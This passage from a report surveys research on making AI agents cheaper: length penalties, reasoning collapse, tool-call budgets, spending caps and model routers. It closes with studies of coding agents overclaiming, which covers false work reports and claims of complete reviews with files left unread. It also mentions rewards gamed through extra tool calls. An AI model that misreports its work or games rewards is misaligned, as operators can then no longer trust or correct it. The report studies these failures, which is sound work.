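| 200 | 86.2% / 5,142 | 87.8% / 4,753 | 89.2% / 4,666 | 88.0% / 4,793 | 88.2% / 5,111 |
| 600 | 88.0% / 3,937 | 80.6% / 1,634 | 76.0% / 1,598 | 83.8% / 1,823 | 87.6% / 2,912 |
| 800 | 87.0% / 2,977 | 67.8% / 970 | 65.4% / 1,005 | 62.8% / 832 | 82.8% / 1,812 |
| 1,200 | 84.4% / 2,255 | 59.6% / 591 | 65.8% / 901 | 61.8% / 991 | 66.2% / 1,453 |

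With β = 0.10, the model cut its token use by 43% between steps 200 and 600 and lost less than one point of accuracy. Over the next 600 steps, it halved its token use again and lost 21 points. A developer who stopped checking at step 600 would have thought the penalty was harmless. Tracking tokens per success would not have revealed the problem either, because that figure fell from about 5,800 at step 200 to 3,300 at step 600 and 2,200 at step 1,200, making the model look best after its accuracy had collapsed.

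This is erosion, but it stops when training ends. A company that deployed the final model would see a one-off drop of about 23 points from the original, while one that deployed the step-600 version would see almost no drop.

Run A, which Lee and colleagues call stable, looks much worse on harder problems. Its accuracy fell from 55.3% to 33.2% on OlympiadBench, a set of 674 olympiad-style problems, and from 30% to 10% on the 30 problems of the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Another of their runs, with a plain length penalty on all answers, collapsed on MATH-500 but still scored 32.5% on OlympiadBench, about the same as run A. Testing run A only on MATH-500, the easier test, would therefore have missed most of the damage, and an operator who tests a cheaper agent only on routine cases could miss it in the same way.

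### Disputed causes

Lee and colleagues attribute the collapse to applying the length term to wrong answers. They argue that the term pushes gently but constantly towards shorter wrong answers in a group with both right and wrong answers, and pushes hard in an all-wrong group, until the model stops reasoning. This would explain why a weight of 0.01 was enough for a collapse, but there are several reasons to doubt this explanation.

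One limitation is the small number of runs. All three runs with a length term on wrong answers collapsed, but so did one of the two without it. If the term made no difference, there would still be a 40% chance that the one surviving run was among those two. Lee and colleagues also report a wider tally, in which all eight configurations with a graded length term on wrong answers collapsed and only one of six others did. That is stronger evidence, but the six include a reward with no length term, which was unlikely to collapse anyway. The eight must also include a method called GRPO-LEAD, even though its printed formula scores every wrong answer −1 regardless of length.

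The formula in the paper also conflicts with the explanation. As printed, it gives a wrong answer a score of −β if the answer is extremely short and 0 if it uses the full token limit, so it favours longer wrong answers. The derivation instead uses a score of −βℓ, which falls as length increases. The formula may contain a misprint. If it is correct, three models collapsed while their reward favoured longer wrong answers, and the explanation does not hold for those runs.

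Lee and colleagues also get the mathematics of the "explosive" updates wrong when they state that the advantage goes to infinity as the lengths in an all-wrong group become nearly equal. For two answers, their formula gives advantages of +1 and −1 however close the lengths are, because the difference in length and the standard deviation shrink together. In a group of 16, no advantage can exceed the square root of 15, or about 3.9. Normalisation can still do harm by making a trivial difference in length count as much as the difference between right and wrong.

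The brevity bonus for right answers, which all five runs shared, may be a simpler explanation. When a model solves nearly nine problems in ten, groups of answers that are all right are much more common than groups that are all wrong, and in the all-right groups the bonus alone determines which answers are favoured. Lee and colleagues offer a version of this explanation for run B, which collapsed without a length term on wrong answers. It could also account for the other three collapses.

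Whatever started the collapse, it lowered the average reward. At step 400, run B solved 87.8% of the test problems, for an average reward of at least 0.878 per problem even without a brevity bonus. At step 1,200 it solved 59.6%, so its average reward could have been at most about 0.77 (0.596 × 1.3), even with the full bonus for every correct answer. An ideal optimiser would have returned to its earlier behaviour. In the collapses that Skalse and colleagues describe, by contrast, the proxy reward kept rising.

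Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model*, describe two ways that training with a length reward can fail. In *length collapse*, the reward rises while the reasoning disappears. In *training collapse*, reward and length fall together. They saw length collapse when they trained Qwen2.5-7B with one published length reward and training collapse when they used another. On Llama 3.1-8B, the reward that had caused length collapse cut the average answer from 697 tokens to 9 and accuracy over five benchmarks from 15.9% to 9.5%. On one of the five, a multiple-choice science test with four options, the model still got 25.8% right, about what guessing would give.

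A developer can detect training collapse from the reward alone and return to an earlier version of the model. An even earlier sign is identical scores within a group. Lee and colleagues report that, in runs that later collapsed, more than half of the groups showed this about 200 steps before accuracy fell. Length collapse is more dangerous for an operator who tracks only the combined score, because that score keeps improving as the collapse happens.

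*Think Dense, Not Long* (Peng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) gives another explanation for lost accuracy, which applies even if wrong answers carry no length penalty. Wrong answers score zero and pull down the group average. By the paper's derivation, training therefore compares a right answer's length with too low a figure, the average length of right answers multiplied by the share of answers that are right. If 4 of 16 answers are right and average 4,000 tokens, the comparison figure is 1,000, and a right answer of average length counts as 3,000 tokens too long.

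But the derivation stops before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, and this division undoes much of the effect. If all four right answers had the same length, it would give them exactly the advantages they would have without a penalty.

In experiments by Peng and colleagues, a plain length penalty caused the largest drop in accuracy, in percentage points, on the easiest test. DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, cut its answers to grade-school problems from 1,700 tokens to 224, and its accuracy fell from 86.9% to 77.2%. On the 2025 AIME its accuracy fell from 31.1% to 27.5%, which is about the same relative loss. Peng and colleagues expect a fixed penalty to do most harm on hard problems, where the model needs long reasoning, but here it also reduced accuracy on easy ones.

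### Questions where length matters

Before any training, He and colleagues examined answer length. They had three Qwen3 models (1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters) answer each question in two mathematics benchmarks 64 times, and compared each answer's length with the average length of the correct answers to the same question.

On questions with a success rate above 25% and up to 75%, accuracy was highest when an answer was about as long as the average right answer or slightly shorter, and it fell when answers were longer or much shorter. Length made little difference on questions that the model almost always or almost never got right.

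Counts from He and colleagues imply that only 36 of the 500 problems in MATH-500 were partly solvable for the smallest model, and 23 for the largest. A benchmark like this can therefore show large token savings with no visible loss of accuracy, because on most questions the model either reasons more than it needs to or cannot find the answer at all. An agent that mostly handles tasks it can solve only some of the time would have less unnecessary reasoning to cut. These are correlations, however. A model may write a long answer because it has already gone wrong, and cutting that answer short would save money without making it correct.

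The team then trained all three models with a reward of correctness minus the fraction of the token limit used, which penalised length equally in right and wrong answers. If Lee and colleagues are right, a penalty of that weight should cause trouble for every model. The smallest model collapsed abruptly after about 35 steps, but the largest produced steadily shorter outputs and stayed accurate whenever it gave an answer.

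The middle model's right answers kept getting shorter, but its wrong answers stayed long and more of its runs ended without a final answer, so average length rose again, which added cost. He and colleagues conjecture that the pressure to be brief had damaged the model's ability to finish a solution. The accuracy of the answers it did give held steady, so an operator who looked only at those would have missed the problem.

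The alternative reward adjusts to each question. It sorts the 16 answers by length and compares the accuracy of the shorter half with that of the longer half. It then favours shorter or longer answers according to which half is more accurate, and length has no effect if they tie. With this reward, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 57.4% accuracy over four benchmarks with 6,907 tokens per answer, compared with 54.8% and 7,767 tokens for GRPO without a length term. For the largest model, the gain in accuracy was one percentage point.

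### Shorter answers without the loss

Lee and colleagues' remedy, called ACOER, gives the brevity bonus only for right answers and adjusts its size according to accuracy. The bonus starts at 0.02 instead of 0.3. ACOER raises it by 2% at a time while accuracy holds, and lowers it by 5% when accuracy has dropped by more than two points over 100 steps. It also measures length against a budget of 85% of the recent average for right answers, so the budget shrinks as the model gets more concise.

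After 1,200 steps the model solved 88.4% of MATH-500 with 2,134 tokens, 62% fewer than the original. On OlympiadBench it matched the original's 55.3% with 46% fewer tokens, where run A had lost 22 points. Accuracy fell from 78.4% to 74.6% on the hardest fifth of the difficulty scale in MATH-500. The team reports one training run per configuration unless it states otherwise. Since one of two runs with the fixed bonus also avoided a collapse on MATH-500, one good run with ACOER is only modest evidence that the adjustments prevent one, though the OlympiadBench result strengthens it.

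The printed formula for the ACOER bonus is also incomplete. It takes the logarithm of 1 + 5 × (1 − ℓ/B), where B is the budget, and that logarithm is undefined for any right answer more than about 2% longer than the recent average. The software presumably cuts the value off somewhere, but a developer working from the paper would have to guess where.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, defend the simplest penalty of all. An answer that passes 4,000 tokens scores zero, and below that limit length doesn't matter. With ordinary GRPO this lowered accuracy, as others had found. Liu and colleagues put the loss down to three faults in the optimisation, and they changed each one:

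- Cutting answers off made the scores within a group noisy. They divided by the standard deviation of the whole batch of questions instead of the group's own.
- GRPO limits how much a single step can raise a token's probability. The limit mostly affected words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", with which a model begins to reconsider, so they raised it.
- Early in training, all 16 answers to nearly half of the questions scored zero, and later all 16 answers to about 40% of them were right. They dropped both kinds of question and drew new ones.

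Switching to the batch's standard deviation can shrink the advantage that short answers get in the all-wrong group. If the batch has a standard deviation of 0.5, the shortest answer in the earlier example gets an advantage of 0.03 under the smaller penalty instead of 1.34.

With these changes, a 7-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote answers that were 69% shorter, and its accuracy rose slightly on all five mathematics benchmarks. A 1.5-billion-parameter version wrote answers that were 77% shorter and also improved on all five. When Liu and colleagues combined the same recipe with other length penalties, the choice of penalty only changed where the models fell on the same trade-off curve between length and accuracy.

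Liu and colleagues and Lee and colleagues disagree less than they seem to. A hard limit treats all correct answers below it alike, and by Lee and colleagues' account, such penalties do not cause collapse. But the results with graded penalties favour Liu and colleagues' view that the optimiser matters more than the form of the penalty. Run B also favours this view, because it ended with a lower score than it had at step 400.

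The improvement in accuracy is harder to interpret, because the main comparison is with the original models, and extra training on mathematics can raise accuracy by itself. When Peng and colleagues trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 with no length penalty, its average accuracy on their four benchmarks rose from 65.0% to 68.1%. A gain like this can hide a small loss caused by shortening. Liu and colleagues shortened the answers of a stronger model, Nemotron-8B, by 55%, but its accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell from 66.4% to 63.5%. They recovered the lost accuracy by adding only the largest quarter of the training changes, scaled down, to the original model, and answers were still 46% shorter.

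### Putting a price on tool calls

Training can lead an agent to make too many tool calls or too few. Many rewards count how many of the necessary steps an agent has completed, so an agent can raise its score by making extra calls, some of which may match those steps. To discourage this, *Synthesize and Reward* (Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues, 2026) sets a budget of calls for each task. A task that needs four calls has a budget of six, and only calls beyond the budget lower the score. The agents trained on 20 simulated services, including a bank, a shop and a calendar, with 343 tools in all.

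Removing the efficiency term lowered results by about nine points in aggregate across three benchmarks, or an average of about three points each if that figure is a sum. In this case, penalising effort improved accuracy, probably because the extra calls had earned reward without checking anything.

The opposite risk is that an agent learns to avoid its tools. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, argue that a uniform penalty can discourage tool use on difficult questions before the agent has learned what the tools are good for. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the refund agent is right 70% of the time from memory and, early in training, only 72% of the time when it opens the order record, because it often misreads it. If each call deducts 0.05 points, answering from memory scores 0.70 and checking scores 0.67. Training then moves the agent away from checking,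 so it never gets the practice that would have made it right 95% of the time. A lower penalty, or one that starts after the agent has learned to read the record, would avoid this.

Chen and colleagues instead make the charge depend on difficulty. At least 2 of the 16 attempts at each question must do without tools, so the training program can see whether the question needs them. A right answer then earns its reward multiplied by

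d + (1 − d) × e^(−β × extra calls).

Here d is the share of attempts that failed, β is the strength of the penalty, and "extra calls" means calls beyond the fewest that any correct attempt used. Extra calls can reduce a correct answer's reward by up to one eighth if 14 of the 16 attempts failed, and by up to seven eighths if only 2 failed.

With Qwen2.5-7B, this method averaged fewer calls than plain GRPO on four question-answering benchmarks (2.08, down from 2.87) and raised the score for matching the correct answers from 46.8 to 51.6. On mathematics, the number of calls did not fall (0.96 with GRPO, 0.99 with this method), but accuracy rose from 60.2% to 63.5%. The method also changes how strongly training adjusts individual tokens, so the gains can't all come from the penalty on calls.

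*SlimSearcher* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains web-search agents with a reward that is zero for a wrong answer. For a correct answer, the reward shrinks as the agent uses more tool calls and tokens than the most efficient correct attempts at the same question. If the correct attempt with the fewest calls used four, one with eight keeps 54% of its reward and one with twelve keeps 24%, before any deduction for tokens.

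The team first trained a research agent, Tongyi-DeepResearch, on economical examples and then with this reward.

| Benchmark | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Rounds of tool calls before | Rounds of tool calls after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XBench-DeepSearch | 71.3% | 79.0% | 14.3 | 5.9 |
| GAIA | 68.2% | 70.9% | 20.6 | 10.6 |
| BrowseComp | 41.0% | 44.7% | 63.7 | 47.6 |
| HLE | 35.8% | 37.6% | 23.9 | 19.8 |

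A version that relied on prompting, presumably by asking the agent to be economical, saved fewer calls and lost accuracy on all four. Xie and colleagues also trained a general model, Qwen3-30B, that had searched too little. Its accuracy on GAIA rose from 33.9% to 69.9%, and its rounds of calls rose from 11.6 to 20.1 despite the charge.

Another experiment supports scoring brevity only on right answers. When Wang and colleagues added their conciseness score to the reward for all answers, right or wrong, the model's correctness score was 9.8% lower than when they counted conciseness only for right answers. But rewarding brevity only on right answers can still favour the cheap method if that method is sometimes right. With the refund agent's success rates of 92% for the cheap method and 98% for the alternative, a brevity bonus of more than 6.5% on right answers gives the cheap method the higher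 average score.

This problem is worse in Xie and colleagues' formula, which divides an attempt's extra calls by the fewest calls made in any right attempt, plus a tiny constant. If one attempt gets the answer from memory, that fewest number is zero, and the reward for every right attempt that used a tool falls to almost nothing. After a single lucky guess about the kettle, an attempt that checked the order record would earn practically no more than one that gave a wrong refund. This may be rare on search questions that hardly anyone could answer from memory, but it would be common in customer support. Chen and colleagues' formula prevents this because a right answer always keeps at least the share d.

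Nearly all of these models are small, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and the search agents have about 30 billion. The collapses happened in mathematics, mostly with one training run per setting, so a developer can't use them to estimate how likely a large commercial model is to collapse. The questions also had known answers, so the training program could identify almost every failure. Few companies could do that for refunds. If half of the refund agent's wrong decisions passed as right, the cheap method would appear to succeed in 96% of cases and the careful one in 99%. A brevity bonus of just over 3% would then make the cheap method score higher.

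## Experiments with spending caps and cheaper models

Capping an agent's spending or switching it to a cheaper model requires no retraining, so experimenters can run the same tasks with and without the change and attribute any difference in results to it.

### A cap on program repair

Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, ran a program-repair agent 5,835 times, with and without a limit on tokens. The agent receives a short Python program with a bug and returns a complete revised version. Software then reports how many hidden tests that version passed, but not which ones, and the agent may try again, for up to ten attempts in total. A run succeeds if any version passes every test.

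The team used two open models. In the main comparison, Qwen3-Coder-30B attempted 136 tasks four times under each of five conditions, so each row below covers 544 runs. The cap was 1,532 tokens, roughly the number used in two attempts. The neutral sentence stated only that the task belonged to a batch of automated evaluations.

| Condition | Runs that succeeded | Tokens per run | Tokens per solved task |
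|---|---|---|---|
| No cap, nothing added | 73.5% | 10,088 | 13,720 |
| No cap, sentence stating a budget | 76.5% | 9,281 | 12,136 |
| Cap, nothing added | 53.5% | 630 | 1,179 |
| Cap, neutral sentence | 60.7% | 602 | 992 |
| Cap, sentence stating the budget | 57.9% | 609 | 1,053 |

The silent cap lowered success by 20 points (95% confidence interval 15.4 to 25.0) and cut token use by 94%.

With the cap, tokens per solved task fell almost twelvefold, from 13,720 to 1,179. But the agent without a cap solved 20 more tasks in every hundred and used 9,458 more tokens per run, so each extra solved task took 9,458 / 0.20, or about 47,000 tokens. At a hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens, the average solved task cost 0.1 cents with the cap and 1.4 cents without it, while each extra one cost 4.7 cents. At that price, the cap loses money whenever a repaired program is worth more than 4.7 cents,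 even though it lowers the average cost.

Most of the extra tokens went to runs that still failed, not to the extra solutions. Even the uncapped runs had a hidden ceiling of 40,000 tokens, and the 136 of 544 that reached it and failed must have used most of the tokens. Only eight other uncapped runs failed. Under the silent cap, all 253 failed runs ended at the cap, and comparison with the uncapped runs implies that about 109 of them would have succeeded with more tokens. Because the cap stops these runs at the same point as runs that would fail anyway, it loses solvable tasks while saving money.

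The drop in success depends on where the operator sets the cap. On a second set of 18 tasks, the success rate was 63.0% with a cap of about one attempt, 70.8% with two and 82.4% with four. The drop also depends on the model. The smaller Qwen3-4B succeeded in 11.1% of 36 uncapped runs and in none of 108 capped ones.

These figures are a poor guide to larger jobs. An agent that works on a whole code repository also uses tokens to navigate it. Nabi and colleagues had planned their decisive test on such tasks with a commercial model, but they had no budget for it and ran compressed models on ordinary processors instead. The model also seems to have recognised some of the tasks, because renaming the functions lowered its uncapped success from 77.2% to 59.8% on a subset. The cap still lowered success by more than 20 percentage points on the renamed programs. The main runs took three days, so they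 can show a one-off drop but not a gradual decline.

### Telling the agent about the cap

Nabi and colleagues expected an agent to waste less of its budget if it knew what the budget was. Stating the budget raised success from 53.5% to 57.9%, but a neutral sentence used as a placebo raised it to 60.7%, so the gain did not confirm their expectation. Compared with the placebo, stating the budget changed success by −2.8 points (confidence interval −6.2 to +0.7). With a cap of one attempt, the difference was −4.2 points, and the interval only just excluded zero. A running countdown of the remaining tokens did no better than a neutral line in the same place, and three other wordings of the budget sentence did not help either.

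It is not clear why an irrelevant sentence added seven points. Nabi and colleagues think any added sentence may change what the model writes. But their placebo sentence also mentioned an evaluation, which might have changed the agent's behaviour, and they tried only one wording.

Whatever its cause, the placebo's benefit complicates before-and-after tests. Suppose a company introduces a cap and rewrites the agent's instructions on the same day. If the rewrite helps as much as the placebo did, the success rate falls from 73.5% to 60.7%, and the company will conclude that the cap lowered it by 13 points instead of 20.

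### Why the results also varied more

The agent's results also varied more between runs with the silent cap. For a task with success probability p, the variance of a pass-or-fail result is p × (1 − p). It is zero if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and peaks at 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time. The average variance per task was 0.035 without the cap and 0.059 with it.

Part of that rise occurred because the cap moved the average success rate towards 50%, where the variance of a pass/fail result is highest. If every task had the average success rate, the variance would rise by 28%, from 0.195 at 73.5% to 0.249 at 53.5%. The measured increase was 69%, so the shift in the average probably doesn't explain all of it, although this comparison is crude.

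Cutting costs can also reduce variance by making an agent worse. Qwen3-4B failed every capped run, so its variance was zero. Operators should therefore read variance together with the success rate, as with the outcome consistency score.

### Escalating too rarely or too often

A spending cap ends a run that is going badly, but an operator can instead escalate the task, passing it to a stronger model or a more careful method. To decide when to escalate, the agent or its router has to estimate the chance of failure, unless a user complains, as in Mahmood's routing game.

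Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, give a simple rule for one such decision, whether to look something up before answering. Let γ be the share of a right answer's value that remains after paying for the lookup. Looking it up is worthwhile if

γ × (chance of being right after the lookup) ≥ (chance of being right without it).

Suppose the refund agent is right 95% of the time after opening the order record, and opening the record reduces the value of a right answer by a tenth, so γ is 0.9. The left side is then 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, so the agent should check when its memory is right 70% of the time and answer directly when it is right 90% of the time. The rule gives a wrong answer a value of zero, the same as no answer. If wrong answers also cause losses, the agent should check more often.

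The rule requires the agent to estimate its own chance of being right, and models can do this very badly. Ding and colleagues found an average gap of about 62 percentage points between a model's stated confidence and its actual success rate on questions about obscure facts. Rescaling the confidence using past results reduced the gap to about 3 points.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk, But Struggle to Predict Which Collaboration Protocol*, measured escalation errors directly. They ran gpt-oss-120b on 4,181 competition mathematics problems using four methods. On the 423 problems they set aside for testing, the methods compared as follows.

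| Method | Problems solved | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| One direct attempt | 56.3% | 18,200 |
| Repeated self-correction | 78.5% | 47,600 |
| Planner, executor and reviewer | 84.9% | 401,900 |
| Discussion among several agents | 88.9% | 622,100 |

Because the team had run every method on every problem, it could check whether a router had picked the cheapest one that worked. A router could err by picking a method too cheap to solve the problem or one that cost more than necessary. A simple rule, which picked whichever method was most often the best choice at each difficulty level, chose too cheap a method on 27.4% of problems and too expensive a method on 12.5%. With gpt-oss-120b as the router, those rates were 18.0% and 33.3%. Llama and Gemma models chose too cheap a method on only 6–11% of problems but too expensive a method on 63–71%.

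Using self-correction on every problem beat some of the routers. The gpt-oss-120b router solved 73.8% of the problems with 71,300 tokens per problem, while self-correction solved more with a third fewer tokens. When Yang and colleagues added the methods' average costs and some examples to the router's instructions, it solved 78.3% but used 88,600 tokens per problem. They also tested a confidence gate, which prompts the model to estimate its chance of success and uses self-correction if the estimate is below 70%. The gate solved 78.0% with 45,000 tokens per problem, about half as many as the router with the added instructions but only about 5% fewer than self-correction on every problem.

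The model was fairly good at recognising its own failures. When a problem it had got wrong was paired with one it had got right, its risk estimate after answering was higher for the wrong one 88% of the time. The estimate was much less useful for choosing among the expensive methods. On 8.8% of the problems, the three-role team was the cheapest method that succeeded, and the average precision in identifying those problems was only 17%.

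*The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why routers misjudge so many tasks. It compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks with a perfect router, which chooses using advance information about which models will answer correctly. Even the best configurations fell 10.6 to 29.4 points short. Most of the shortfall came from hard questions, which few of the available models could answer. The routers had mainly learned which models were good on average, so they sent hard questions to the same models as easy ones. Training on 13 times as many questions, with larger and better-adapted text encoders, added only 1.24 points on average. Lu and colleagues suggest that a router may need part of a model's attempt as input before it selects a model.

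### Choosing the cheapest router that passes

An operator can choose a router by auditing several candidates on sample requests and deploying the cheapest one that passes. Hu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) found in *When the Cheapest Feasible Router Fails* that 32.22% of the routers deployed this way broke their service limits on new data.

A router may decline some requests, so each limit set both a maximum error rate on the requests it answered and a minimum share of requests it had to answer. The data came from RouterBench, which records the answers and costs of many models on 19 families of tasks. The team built routers on 20% of each family, audited them on another 20% and tested the chosen one on the remaining 60%. In more than half of the breaches, the router answered too few requests but stayed within the maximum error rate.

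Cheap routers save money by using weaker models or by declining more requests, both of which bring them closer to the limits. Suppose the limit is 30% wrong answers and the operator audits each router on 200 requests. A router with a true error rate of 32% should fail, but the number of errors in a sample varies by chance. About 30% of the time, the sample will contain 60 or fewer errors and the router will pass.

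Suppose the operator has ten such routers, along with a more expensive one whose true error rate is 20%. If the audit results were independent, there would be a 97% chance that at least one of the ten passes, and the operator would then deploy it because it is cheaper than the sound one. In practice the operator would probably audit all the routers on the same requests, which would make the results less independent and the chance smaller. Still, an operator following the rule would be choosing from routers near the limit whose measured error rates were low by luck.

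One remedy is a safety margin. If the operator accepted only routers with at most 25% measured errors, each bad router would pass about 2% of the time, and the chance of accepting at least one of ten bad routers would be below 20%. A limit of 20% measured errors would reject nearly all the bad routers, but it would also reject the sound router almost half the time. Margins worked better in the experiment than in this example.

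| Rule | Cases in which it deployed a router | Deployed routers that broke the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest router that passes | 91.82% | 32.22% |
| Choose on one sample, audit on another | 63.00% | 21.08% |
| Margin of 0.05 | 87.72% | 7.25% |
| Margin of 0.10 | 86.32% | 1.78% |
| Margin of 0.15 | 82.74% | 0.38% |
| MARC-P | 85.79% | 0.73% |

Auditing a second sample helped less than adding a margin, because a router slightly over the limit can still pass a fresh audit by luck. Unlike the first rule, the margin rules also accept a somewhat higher price for more headroom, and this change alone lowered the breach rate to 24.40%.

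The team's own method, MARC-P, resamples the audit records many times to get a pessimistic estimate for each router, and requires that estimate to clear the limits by 0.05. Among the routers that qualify, it considers those costing at most 25% more than the cheapest and picks the one with the most headroom. If none qualifies, it deploys nothing. The routers it deployed cost about 2.4 times as much per request as those the first rule deployed, though the two rules did not deploy in exactly the same cases. MARC-P was not clearly more expensive or much more reliable than a plain margin of 0.10, so an operator could reasonably use the plain margin.

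Larger audits also helped. When Hu and colleagues audited 40% of the data instead of 10%, MARC-P deployed a router that then broke its limit in 0.42% of all cases, down from 1.34%. MARC-P also chose cheaper routers with the larger audit, and those savings can offset part of the cost of auditing.

The limits were loose, allowing error rates of 30%, 50% or 70% and requiring a router to answer only 40% or 60% of requests. Yet under the strictest combination, the cheapest passing router broke the limit in 652 of 1,236 deployments, or 53%. The experiment used stored benchmark answers, so the new requests resembled the audited ones. Because live traffic changes over time, it would presumably cause more breaches. In a second experiment, routers that learn from the text of each request broke the limit in 334 of 983 deployments, or 34%.

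A router that passes its audit by luck can also appear to get worse later. In the invented example, a bad router that passes has an average error rate of about 28% in the audit but 32% in use. A monthly chart would show reliability falling, although nothing about the router has changed.

Real losses can build up if the operator keeps searching for cheaper routers. If a new router with a 32% error rate becomes available each month, and the operator audits each one on fresh requests, the chance that at least one passes within a year is about 99%. An operator who switches whenever a cheaper router passes will probably end up with a bad one.

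### Training a router to save money

*xRouter* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) included cost in the reward used to train a router. The router is a 7-billion-parameter model that can answer a question itself or call one of about a dozen others. A wrong answer earns nothing, and a right one earns K − λC, where K is a fixed bonus, C is the cost of the calls and λ is the weight of the cost penalty. The team trained three versions with different values of λ. The table compares the versions with the middle and highest values.

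| Test | Accuracy, middle penalty | Accuracy, strongest penalty | Change in cost per question | Change in cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 67.7% | 42.3% | −10% | +44% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 71.7% | 60.6% | −71% | −66% |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 76.7% | 50.0% | −44% | −14% |

On the programming test, the strongest penalty cut the cost by a tenth but lowered the score by 25 points, so each right answer cost more. On the other two tests, the less reliable version had the lower cost per success, as in the refund example.

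A stronger penalty did not always make the router cheaper or worse. On LiveBench, a mixed set of tasks, the router with the strongest penalty cost 23% more than the one with the middle penalty and scored about four points higher. Qian and colleagues trained one router per penalty weight, so some of these differences may come from chance in training. They also write that the strongest penalty gave the best result on LiveCodeBench, but their table shows it gave the worst of the three.

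### Price and reliability on longer tasks

A cheap model that does well on short tasks may do badly on long ones. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten open models on 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, and sorted the tasks by how long they would take a person. Average success fell from 76.3% on tasks of up to five minutes to 52.1% on tasks of two hours or more. The ranking of the models also changed with task length.

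| Model | Up to 5 min | 5–30 min | 30–120 min | 2 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 89.9% | 78.8% | 66.7% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 93.9% | 81.8% | 82.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 92.9% | 84.8% | 79.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 47.5% | 22.2% | 34.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 44.4% | 37.4% | 54.5% |

GLM-4.5 Air had the highest score on the shortest tasks but came fourth on the longest. Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B scored almost the same on short tasks but were 20 points apart on the longest. An operator who tested only short tasks would miss this gap and choose between the two by price.

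Differences between models can widen on longer tasks because errors accumulate. If a long task is like four short ones in a row, a model that succeeds on 95% of short tasks will complete 81% of the long ones, and a model that succeeds on 75% will complete 32%. On the 30–120-minute tasks, eight of the ten models did better than this calculation predicts, although Khanal and colleagues argue that success falls faster than predicted for most models.

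The type of work mattered more than its length. The team gave partial credit for incomplete work, and the average score fell from 0.90 on the shortest software tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. Some documents that would take a person 45 to 60 minutes needed only four to eight tool calls. Operators who process documents therefore have less reason to worry that a model will fail on longer jobs.

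Khanal and colleagues report that ranking models by reliability per dollar gives a sharply different order on long tasks than on short ones, but they give few prices and no full ranking. Output tokens cost $0.28 per million with DeepSeek V3 and $0.10 with Llama 3.3 70B. If both models wrote equally long outputs and input were free, a success with DeepSeek would cost about 2.2 times as much as one with Llama on the shortest tasks, 1.2 times as much on 30–120-minute tasks and 1.9 times as much on the longest. Llama's advantage would be smaller on the longer tasks, but it would still rank ahead of DeepSeek.

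The order reverses once each failure costs a few cents. Runs in the study cost about half a cent on average. Across all tasks over 30 minutes, DeepSeek succeeded 83.2% of the time and Llama 44.6%, so a loss of a few cents per failure would outweigh any likely difference in price.

### Savings without a loss

Some savings come from removing work that wasn't helping. Nabi and colleagues cite a system called Agentless, which replaced an open-ended programming agent with a fixed sequence of finding the fault, repairing it and checking the repair. The cost per problem fell from about $2.50 to $0.70, and the system solved more problems.

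A cheaper router can also nearly match an expensive one on some tasks. On OlympiadBench, the middle version of xRouter scored 83% at about a ninth of the cost of routing with GPT-5, which scored 84%. GPT-5-nano, a small model not specially trained as a router, scored 82% at little more than half of xRouter's cost. On the 2024 AIME, however, GPT-5 scored 89%, GPT-5-nano 77% and xRouter 74%, so the same saving came with a drop of 12 to 15 points.

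Khanal and colleagues also gave their agents a scratchpad for notes, which the software added to the instructions at every step. The notes took up steps and tokens, but they didn't raise the partial-credit score of any of the ten models on tasks over 30 minutes. Kimi K2.5 did worst with the scratchpad, scoring 0.71 compared with 0.85 without it.

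## Experiments on unfinished work reported as finished

In the experiments on spending caps, hidden tests showed which repairs had failed. A company often has only the agent's own account of its work, and if that account is wrong, the failure may never be counted in the reward. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with the session records. In 162 of them (37%), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the records supported. The paper also examined 339 claims that agents withdrew after users challenged them, and 69% of these overstated success. Users needed an average of 4.3 further messages to resolve such a problem.

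### Reviews with unread files

An agent is *overclaiming* when it reports doing work that its transcript shows it did not do. This definition requires no judgement about the agent's intentions or the quality of its work. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured overclaiming in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* using OverclaimBench, a set of five file-review tasks.

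The tasks were a security audit, an infrastructure review, a release check, a review of mathematical proofs and a sprint-planning brief for a software team. Each had between 100 and 519 files and one to four planted defects, such as full payment-card numbers stored by a billing service. All the files for a task fit in every model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The security audit's files totaled only about 17,000 tokens.

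Twelve models each ran every task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews. The eight commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, ran in their makers' command-line software.

To detect unread files, the team listed every line that appeared in only one file. They counted a file as read only if the output of a tool call included at least one of its unique lines; seeing the file's name was not enough. Claude Opus 4.8 then compared each agent's final report with the list of unread files.

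Agents left at least one required file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). In 52.8% of these incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review. In another 27.5%, it did not mention the gap, although the instructions asked it to explain how it had scoped the review. Smyth and colleagues call both kinds of report misleading. The share of incomplete runs with misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. An operator who relied on these reports to count incomplete reviews would have found only about a fifth of them.

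| Type of run | Planted defects missed |
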